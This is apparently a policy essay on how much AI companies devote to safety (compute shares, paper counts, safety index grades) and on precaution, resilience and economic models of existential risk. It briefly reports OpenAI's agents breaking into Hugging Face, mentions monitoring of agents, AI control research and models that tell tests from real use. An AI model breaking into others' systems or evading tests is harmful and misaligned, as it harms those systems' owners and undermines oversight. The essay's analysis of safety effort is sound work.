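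The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that this came to 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's compute then tripled annually, as its spending on compute has, reaching 2,700 units in the fourth year. Safety would get 20 units that year, or 0.7 percent, if the pledge meant 20 percent annually, and 5 units, or 0.2 percent, if it meant 5 percent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while safety's share of its compute fell below 1 percent. When American senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that the commitment ran over several years, and on the original terms it has until July 2027.

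### What companies disclose now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. If safety received the same share of its spending, Anthropic would be spending about $1.2 billion a year on it, a little more than Coefficient Giving's expected commitments.

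The 6 percent is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, and it covers a single week, which may be unusual because one large training run can increase the compute used for capability research while it lasts. The figure also excludes the chips used to serve customers. If customers used half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would get about 3 percent of the total. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, which would make later ones easier to trust.

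Companies can also make their safety spending look larger by comparing it with a smaller total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A company with the same budget that spent $100 million on compute for safety could truthfully report that as 20 percent of the cost of its final training runs or 2 percent of its research compute.

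OpenAI has published a figure for its new monitoring, which uses AI models to watch what other AI models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that it needs about a fifth more compute. The figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it covers compute used in operation. Monitoring is prevention work and may stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems, but it does much less than research to show how to make the next model trustworthy. If a job needs 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 17 percent of the total. That is almost three times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the ratio doesn't measure the companies' relative commitment to safety, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute.

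Each of these percentages depends on what a company counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that would limit such work. They want to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by relabelling projects, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that belongs there. Work that serves both safety and capability, such as making coding agents more reliable, would probably count as capability research. A company's safety share could therefore be well below its own estimate.

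Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could produce the figures. It would log every job run on its chips, with the hours used, chip type, user and model. It would then weight the hours by each chip's power, which matters if safety teams get the oldest chips, and publish the totals for capability research and for everything else. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the simplest version of this, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

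Safety researchers outside the companies have much less compute. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's programme for outside researchers usually gives $1,000 of credit for using its models, and OpenAI's gives up to $1,000. That is enough to query a finished model many times but not to train one.

### Grades for companies

Because companies disclose so little about their resources, the AI Safety Index grades them on what outsiders can see. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI safety and governance judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for existential safety, where no company did better than D+.

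None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget, headcount or share of compute. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it could not assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft. A company that spends heavily on safety without disclosing it may therefore get a low grade, and another may gain marks for policies that took little effort to write.

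The index is more useful for following one company over time, because 35 of the indicators also appeared in the previous edition. But a grade can fall because a company stops answering questions. xAI's grade fell from D to F in an edition for which it did not return the questionnaire, its first failure to do so since the original edition. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, but the team may not have existed or the company may not have disclosed it. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a small difference between two companies' grades means little.

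### When AI systems do the research

Compute shares matter more as AI systems take over research. A company that relies on human researchers has to find and train people before it can do much more safety work, while one whose AI agents do the research can expand a project by giving it more chips. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the July week that the company measured. That was twice the share for safety, though the two figures may overlap, since agents can work on safety too.

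A company might have 1,000 human researchers, 100 of them on safety, and enough chips to run 50,000 AI agents that each do as much work as one person. If it gives safety 6 percent of those chips, 3,000 agents work on safety, and safety gets about 6 percent of all research effort, human and artificial. Moving another 100 people to safety would raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving another 6 percent of the chips would almost double it. Anyone who counted only staff would miss the second change. The example assumes that agents are as useful for safety research as for capability research, which is doubtful where results are hard to check.

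Chips are also easier to reassign than people. A company could double the share of its chips used for safety during the week an auditor visits and reverse the change afterwards, so an average over a year would be more informative than a single measurement.

The effect of raising safety's share of compute also depends on where the compute comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each one arrives, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. Two companies could therefore report the same rise in safety's share even if only one had slowed its capability research.

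### Two percent or eight percent of papers

Papers are easier to count than staff or chips because they are public. The most quoted figure comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research. Semafor reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. It also pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funds safety research and might like it to look scarce, but ETO's broad definition of safety makes the share larger.

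In 2026 a project with a small grant from the training organisation BlueDot Impact produced a much higher figure. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model classed 2,328 of them as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a still higher share of 12.5 percent, with 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI.

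| Papers counted | What counts as safety | Years | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles worldwide with English titles or abstracts | Broad; includes fairness and explainability | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| Accepted papers at three conferences | Narrower; leaves out fairness and most general reliability | 2019 | 0.3% |
| The same conferences, without NeurIPS | The same | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities | Safety and reliability, before and after release | January 2020–March 2025 | 12% |

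A narrower definition should give a smaller share, and it did in 2019, when safety's share was 0.3 percent at the conferences and 2 percent in ETO's data for the surrounding years. So the higher figure for 2026 must come from the sample and the date. ETO's sample covers AI research of every kind, such as a hospital's attempt to read scans automatically, and few researchers doing such work have reason to write about misaligned models. The conferences attract many of the people who develop and study the models. ETO's period also ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas safety's share at the conferences rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024.

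ETO's later figures don't settle whether the worldwide share is rising too. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent of the total. But that period shares five of its six years with the earlier one, so even a sharp rise in 2023 would barely have moved the percentage. The database or the way ETO classifies articles has probably also changed between updates. ETO's figures imply about 13,500 articles with American authors for 2018 to 2023, while its current tables list 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The newer period should contain more, because American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024.

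Small sorting errors can also have large effects when safety papers are rare. If ETO's classifier wrongly labelled 1 percent of other AI articles as safety research, those mistakes would make up about half of the 2 percent it counts as safety research. ETO warns that its classifier produces false positives. At the conferences, the estimate for 2019 rests on nine papers. If the language model missed three others that year, the actual rise to 2026 would be about 19-fold instead of 25-fold. The 2026 estimate is more reliable because it rests on 999 papers.

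Safety's share also depends on which topics count as safety. Over the whole period, the conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training (which includes training on human feedback) and 298 on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A sceptic might regard the first group as product development and the second as ordinary computer security. Together they make up 32 percent of the safety papers. If the proportion was the same in 2026, leaving them out would lower safety's share that year from 8.3 to 5.6 percent. Leaving out the 657 papers on interpretability as well would lower it to 3.3 percent.

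Toner and Acharya (2022) made such choices at every step of *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They grouped papers by their citations, which can reveal related work that uses different vocabulary, and then used a keyword search to pick out 42 groups. They left "distributional shift" out of the search because the phrase, though it describes a real safety problem, appears all over machine learning. After reading titles, they kept 13 groups. They then checked samples of papers and discarded any group in which less than 40 percent seemed relevant, which left eight groups with 15,197 papers. They warned that these still contained some irrelevant papers and that many relevant ones were probably elsewhere.

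A total can also hide how unevenly researchers spread their attention across topics. Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers concern AI control, meaning ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm. Five concern "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Much of this work appears in blog posts and reports, so the conference figures understate it. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when AI is used, such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medicine or finance.

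### Safety papers from outside the safety field

The conference project also searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a match. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did, or 16 percent. The project estimates that the search misses about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would add only about 17 papers to the 2026 count.

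Most of the recent growth therefore comes from researchers outside the organisations that donors track and headcounts include. This supports critics who say the usual totals omit much university work. If each of the other 804 papers took one person-year of work, the total would be 804 FTEs, more than McAleese's entire technical count. The true number could be half or double that, since a paper may take one student a few months or five people a year.

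It is less clear how much those papers help prevent a catastrophe. The project tried to score papers for their relevance to existential risk, but gave up because language models judged it badly and people sometimes disagreed. A paper on a new way to trick chatbots may count as safety research but have little bearing on whether a far more capable model would stay under control. Critics who measure prevention by volume can point to all 954 papers, while people worried about a few specific dangers may find only a small fraction useful.

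### What companies publish and what they keep

Counts of companies' safety papers differ even on which company publishes most. The AI Safety Index lists publications from 2023 to May 2026 that are relevant to extreme risks. The list has 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies. In the conference data, which go back to 2019, DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. The conference count includes any paper with at least one author from the company, which favours companies that work with many universities. It also leaves out everything that Anthropic publishes only on its own websites.

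Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure safety's share of three companies' research. Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke, because people in the field generally rank the company first for safety.

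Readers soon pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog that Finke's program had not searched. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its effort on frontier models. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would use it. They have less reason to hide safety research, which can improve their reputation and rarely helps a competitor. Finke had expected successful capability work to appear after about six months, but the reader who raised the objection replied that frontier companies rarely share it at all.

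Counting published papers can badly misstate how much of a company's research is on safety. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects in a year, so safety makes up 10 percent of its research. If it publishes half of the safety projects and 5 percent of the capability projects, it produces 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers, and safety's published share is 53 percent. The next year the company does the same work but publishes 10 percent of its capability projects, perhaps to advertise a new coding product. Safety's published share falls to 36 percent. Finke suggested that something like this might explain Anthropic's decline.

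Companies sometimes hold back safety research too. Finke reports that safety researchers at DeepMind find it harder than their peers elsewhere to get permission to publish. Safety's share of published papers could therefore be lower than its share of all research, though secrecy about capability research probably has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Selective publication also biases broader counts. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety and reliability made up at least 15 percent of company papers and at most 13 percent of university papers. Companies may care more about safety, or they may only publish less of their other research.

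The same doubt applies to the conference figure of 8.3 percent, because its denominator leaves out any capability research that companies don't publish. The figure describes public research fairly well, but it can't measure how frontier companies divide their effort.

| Count | Latest figure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | About 1,100 FTEs in 2025 | The rough size of the organisations that work on safety | Part-time safety work in companies, most university work, or the ratio to capability staff |
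| Safety's share of compute | 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026 | How a company divides a resource that increasingly determines how much research it does | Other companies' shares, how useful the work is, or what happens in other weeks |
| Company ratings | C+ for the best company, F for three | Which practices companies make public, and how these change | How much money, staff or compute a company gives to safety |
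| Papers worldwide | About 2% of AI articles | Whether safety is a common topic across all AI research | Recent trends, unpublished work, or relevance to extreme risks |
| Conference papers | 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026 | How quickly safety has become a mainstream research topic | Work published elsewhere, or effort inside companies |
| Company publications | 46 from Anthropic since 2023, none from four of nine companies | Which companies share safety research that others can use | Safety's share of a company's research |

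## How much caution uncertain risks justify

Anthropic measured its research compute for one week in July and found that safety work used about 6 percent. That share is far too small if the next model has a fair chance of escaping its developers' control, but it is plenty if the worst that models will ever do is embarrass their developers. A ratio can therefore show a shortfall only when it is compared with a standard for how much safety work is enough.

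People disagree about how much caution uncertain risks justify. An economist would keep spending on prevention until the next dollar averts less than a dollar of expected harm, which requires an estimate of the odds. Precautionary principles are meant for decisions when nobody can estimate the odds well. Sceptics about catastrophe would spend little on preventing it under either approach. Other critics want to spend more on prevention, but they would use the money to make society more resilient instead of making models safer.

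### The weak principle

The best-known precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a country facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures.

The principle concerns the environment, but it is easy to apply to AI. For example, companies test models before release to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. A weapon that started a pandemic would do serious and irreversible damage, so the principle covers the threat. Scientists don't know how much a model would help, since a novice would still need materials and laboratory skill. The tests are also cheap compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Under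 the principle, a company therefore can't use the lack of proof as a reason to skip them.

Some companies already take precautions against uncertain risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025. Their tests had not shown that the models would help novices make weapons, but had not ruled it out.

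Principle 15 does not set a level of spending. It removes one excuse for inaction, but it covers only "cost-effective" measures, so costs and benefits still have to be weighed. A person who thinks prevention already gets enough money can therefore accept it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions a "truism", though a useful one when interest groups demand unambiguous proof of harm. Sunstein would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. By that rule, research on AI catastrophes deserves funding well before anyone can show that one is likely.

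### Stronger versions

Other formulations of the precautionary principle drop the limit to cost-effective measures, so they can require precautions that a cost-benefit analysis would reject, as *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes a risky activity. An AI company would then have to show that its model was safe. Sunstein notes that the effect of this rule depends entirely on what the company must show. It could show that the model passes a list of tests, but not that the model will never do serious harm.

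Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The last column applies them to AI.

| Version | Rule | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial risk does not rule out regulation | Governments may require weapons tests before anyone proves that models help attackers |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which harm has appeared or experts predict it | Companies release only models clearly weaker than any that testers consider dangerous |
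| Best available technology | Use the best protection available, unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Every company adopts the strongest safeguards that any company has |
| Prohibition | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | Nobody trains a more capable model without first showing that it would stay under control |

Current spending might satisfy the non-preclusion version of the precautionary principle. The best-technology version would require careless companies to spend as much on safeguards as the most careful company does. The prohibition version would halt most frontier capability research, so the ratio of capability to prevention spending would fall sharply even if donors gave no more to prevention than they do now.

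### When the worst case should decide

Ordinary decision theory works well when people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule for the remaining cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It relies on maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A person who always followed maximin would never cross a road to collect a prize. Gardiner therefore restricts it, drawing on John Rawls, to decisions that meet four conditions:

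- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a way that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they fear are realistic.

Whether AI meets the condition about probabilities depends on the danger. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, so people can estimate that risk in the usual way. For dangers that only future models might pose, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, so the condition plausibly holds.

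Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. If one company stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead, so the worst outcome of stopping could be as bad as that of continuing. A halt that every company observed would be easier to justify.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to wait a few years for more capable AI, but someone with an incurable disease is not, if AI might help to find a cure. The condition could hold for a delay of a few months, but hardly for a permanent ban.

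The demand for realism keeps the principle from covering every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Hopster notes that Henry Shue called this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Sceptics about catastrophic AI risk think that the usual scenarios are too unrealistic to meet it. For people who find those scenarios realistic, Gardiner's conditions best support a short delay by all the leading companies after a model does badly in tests. The conditions give much less support to basing decisions about AI as a whole on its worst case.

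### Lives lost to delay

In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that because regulation creates dangers too, the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

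Suppose a company has finished a model that would help scientists design medicines, but can't rule out that it would also help terrorists design a pathogen. The company considers holding the model back for six months of tests. If the medicines would save 200,000 lives a year and the delay would push all of them back by six months, 100,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. The strong principle forbids both releasing the model, because of the pathogen, and waiting, because of the patients. A defender could reply that the Wingspread statement covers only activities and that waiting is not an activity, but the principle would then give no weight to the patients' deaths.

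Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, an epidemic that began with an AI model would be widely known, but the patients who died because a medicine came six months late would be hard to identify.

The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what limits medical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the argument that the bottleneck is clinical trials, not the discovery of new drugs. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, the six-month delay might postpone only a tenth of the benefit and lead to 10,000 deaths instead of 100,000. Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to speed up trials. That would save lives, but delaying the model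 would then lead to more deaths. During the tests, the company could give vetted laboratories access to the model, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Defenders of precaution reply that irreversible harms differ in kind from other harms. Each patient's death is also irreversible, so their argument has to be about whether society can correct its mistake. If the delay proves needless, the company can end it and prevent further deaths from it, but no later decision can undo the harm if the pathogen kills most of humanity.

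A gamble that people face only once also leaves more room for caution. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip for ten dollars or nothing with a sure four dollars. Reasonable people may differ over a single flip, but nearly all would choose the flips over a long series, because the average would be very close to five dollars per flip. Drug regulators make many decisions, so good and bad luck partly cancel out, but extinction could happen only once, and no later success would make up for it.

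This reply supports a narrower principle, which covers only irreversible catastrophes. The company can't use that principle to decide how many patients' lives a small cut in the risk of such a catastrophe is worth. Delay can also have irreversible effects, for instance if it gives a rival with weaker safeguards a permanent lead.

Buchak proposes a standard between ordinary decision theory and strong precaution. Ordinary theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak allows a cautious person to give worse outcomes more weight than that. For a gamble with two outcomes:

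value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r*(*p*) is the weight the person gives it. In ordinary expected utility theory, *r*(*p*) is *p*. A cautious person might use *p*², which gives the better outcome less weight.

Suppose that releasing the medical model immediately has a 99 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0, and that six months of tests would remove the danger. In ordinary theory, immediate release is worth 99, so the delay is justified if it loses less than 1 percent of the benefit. For a person who uses *p*², immediate release is worth about 98, so the limit rises to about 2 percent. With *p*⁵ it is about 5 percent. Strong precaution justifies the delay no matter how much of the benefit is lost.

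Buchak argues that people who choose for others without knowing how much risk they would accept should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The argument is about climate policy and gives great weight to harm to future people. It applies less well to the medical model, because for a dying patient delay is the worst case.

Buchak's case for caution also differs from Gardiner's. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from the extra weight that people may give to bad outcomes. A reliable estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would undermine Gardiner's case, which depends on the probabilities being unknown, but not Buchak's.

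### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that are useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. AI capabilities change quickly, and researchers need time to study what each change does to society.

If a law required every company to run a particular safety test, the test could become worthless while the law stayed in force, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But a government that waited for the first AI-assisted biological attack before accepting that the danger was real would be too late to protect the victims.

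The report itself shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That was far from a permanent loss of control, but the report that legislators could read that month described older models.

One partial solution is an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to add specific protections if a model reaches a specific capability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically take this form. The approach postpones expensive measures until there is a reason for them, but it works only if tests detect the capability in time.

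Uncertainty about AI risks is a better argument against some kinds of prevention than others. If a funder pays for safety research too early, the main loss is money, and the research may supply evidence about the risks. A premature ban can do harm for years, because laws are hard to repeal. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to delay safety research, though it is a better reason to give strict laws an expiry date.

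### Doubts about catastrophe

Some critics deny that an AI catastrophe is realistic enough to plan for. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. They say the feared machine carries out a harmless command so literally that it deceives people, seizes resources and removes anyone in its way, yet to overpower humanity it would have to cope with endless situations its makers never foresaw. A chess engine is just as literal, but it only has to deal with legal positions on a board.

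Archer and Suhendra think that coping with such situations requires the ability to question a plan when events show it to be absurd. In their view, a machine with that ability would not follow an absurd command to the end, and a machine without it is not general enough to take over the world. They think today's language models lack the ability, so they regard the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of how limited AI still is.

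If Archer and Suhendra are right, money spent on stopping a runaway superintelligence is wasted. Their argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine able to question a plan would give it up. A con artist understands what the victim wants and carries on anyway, and a capable model might likewise recognise that its developers would object to a plan and still pursue it. A machine also doesn't need to be fully general to do great damage, and Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses other risks.

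The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more radically that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text and match photographs of faces, and grouping them under one name is partly a marketing device. If so, "AI risk" is no better defined, and a total of efforts to prevent it combines unrelated things. This is a fair complaint about broad counts of safety papers, which can include work on both biased credit scoring and runaway models. It applies less to a count restricted to the large general-purpose models of a few known companies, because one can describe those models and their dangers without the term "AI".

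Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expressed milder doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, and objected to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Someone who shares this view can still think that much more work is needed to prevent AI risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay with Rishi Bommasani shows.

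### Resilience instead of restraint

In that essay, Kapoor and colleagues predict that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society. But they expect the pace of that transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They criticise company heads who think superintelligence will easily overcome these obstacles. They believe some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. They also reject the opposite view, that existing institutions should stay as they are and technology should fit around them.

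Kapoor and colleagues argue for a different kind of prevention, resilience, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, one company's well-behaved model offers little protection, because an attacker can use another company's. But a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model wrote the malicious code. They therefore treat alignment (making models behave as people intend) as one defence among many. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want to make it central.

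The report by Bengio and colleagues divides resilience into four functions and gives examples of each. Kapoor and Bommasani helped write it and Narayanan was a senior adviser on it, so the two sources are not independent.

| Function | Against a biological attack | Against a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Find and repair weaknesses in advance |
| Absorb | Detect the outbreak early, trace contacts and quarantine | Isolate infected systems while backups keep vital services running |
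| Recover | Use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Rebuild systems from offline copies |
| Adapt | Strengthen international rules on biosecurity | Reward better security and the reporting of incidents |

All these measures count as prevention work, so Kapoor and colleagues agree with many safety researchers that prevention is neglected. But they mean mainly that society is unprepared, while the safety researchers mean mainly that too few people study how to make models safe. The usual counts can't settle this disagreement because they leave out most resilience work. ETO excludes AI tools that detect intruders, and Coefficient Giving lists its biosecurity grants separately from AI. If a donor moved $100 million from alignment research to vaccine stockpiles, the AI safety total would fall, even though Kapoor and colleagues might think prevention had improved.

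It is hard to tell whether resilience is the most neglected part, but the claim is plausible for projects aimed specifically at AI and doubtful for resilience as a whole. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", but Bengio and colleagues describe the same pledge as covering several causes, of which AI resilience is one. The $250 million that Manifund expects from the foundation in 2026 is 1 percent of the pledge. Other sums are much smaller, such as a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in British government grants. However, governments also pay for vaccines and computer security for reasons unrelated to AI, and much of that spending would help in an AI-assisted attack.

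The way organizations depend on each other's precautions is a better argument for a shortfall than the size of these sums. A hospital that stops a computer virus also protects everyone connected to it but pays the whole cost itself, so it will tend to spend too little. One sector's preparations can also fail because of problems in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

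Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about which resilience measures work against harm from AI, and warn that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Society may also have less time to prepare than Kapoor and colleagues expect. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, conclude that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. This strengthens the case for resilience but weakens the assumption that slow institutions will delay AI's adoption. There would be even less time if AI took over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, although expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests.

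Society could recover from some dangers, such as cyberattacks and most epidemics. Against these, a dollar spent on resilience, including backups and vaccines, may well achieve more than a dollar spent on making one company's model safer. But resilience helps only if enough people survive, so only measures that act beforehand can protect against extinction. These include making models safer, keeping them from attackers and stopping an attack before it spreads.

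## Calculating how much prevention would be worth paying for

Governments put a price on human life when they decide whether a safety rule for cars or chemicals is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applied the same method to the danger that AI will kill everyone. Jones concluded that in most of the cases considered, the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) to reduce that danger. Gilson (2026) puts this at more than $310 billion a year, nearly 170 times what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

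### From Covid to AI

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Lockdowns and people's own caution cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI will be at least as dangerous over the next decade, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be reasonable. Jones treats the comparison only as suggestive, because the pandemic was short and it is far from clear that 4 percent was the right amount.

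A firmer starting point is the price American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that such figures come mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. If workers each want another $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected extra death.

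At that price, avoiding a 0.3 percent chance of death is worth $30,000. The response to Covid cost about $3,400 per American (4 percent of GDP per person, which is roughly $85,000), so it was worthwhile if it removed at least a ninth of the danger. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death from AI would be worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. But spending 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years would cost about $85,000 per person, so it would have to remove at least 85 percent of that danger to be worthwhile. Deciding how much to spend therefore requires an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the danger, as well as the value of a life.

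### How Jones links spending to risk

Jones assumes that money can remove part of the danger, and that each further sum removes less than the one before. In a slightly rearranged form, the function is:

remaining risk = (1 − *φ*) × *δ* + *φ* × *δ* × (1 − *ξ*)ⁿ

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. The exponent *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, *δ* is 1 percent, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 percent.

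In Jones's model, the rule of spending until the next dollar no longer pays for itself becomes:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

In this formula, *s* is the share of GDP spent on prevention, and *η* is the effectiveness of that spending, measured as the percentage by which the danger falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The danger that remains is *δ*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in multiples of a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a deliberately low *η* of 0.01 and a danger of 1 percent, the right side of the formula is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

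That is a rough minimum. In Jones's full model, with a risk that arrives in ten years, the recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of those years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one.

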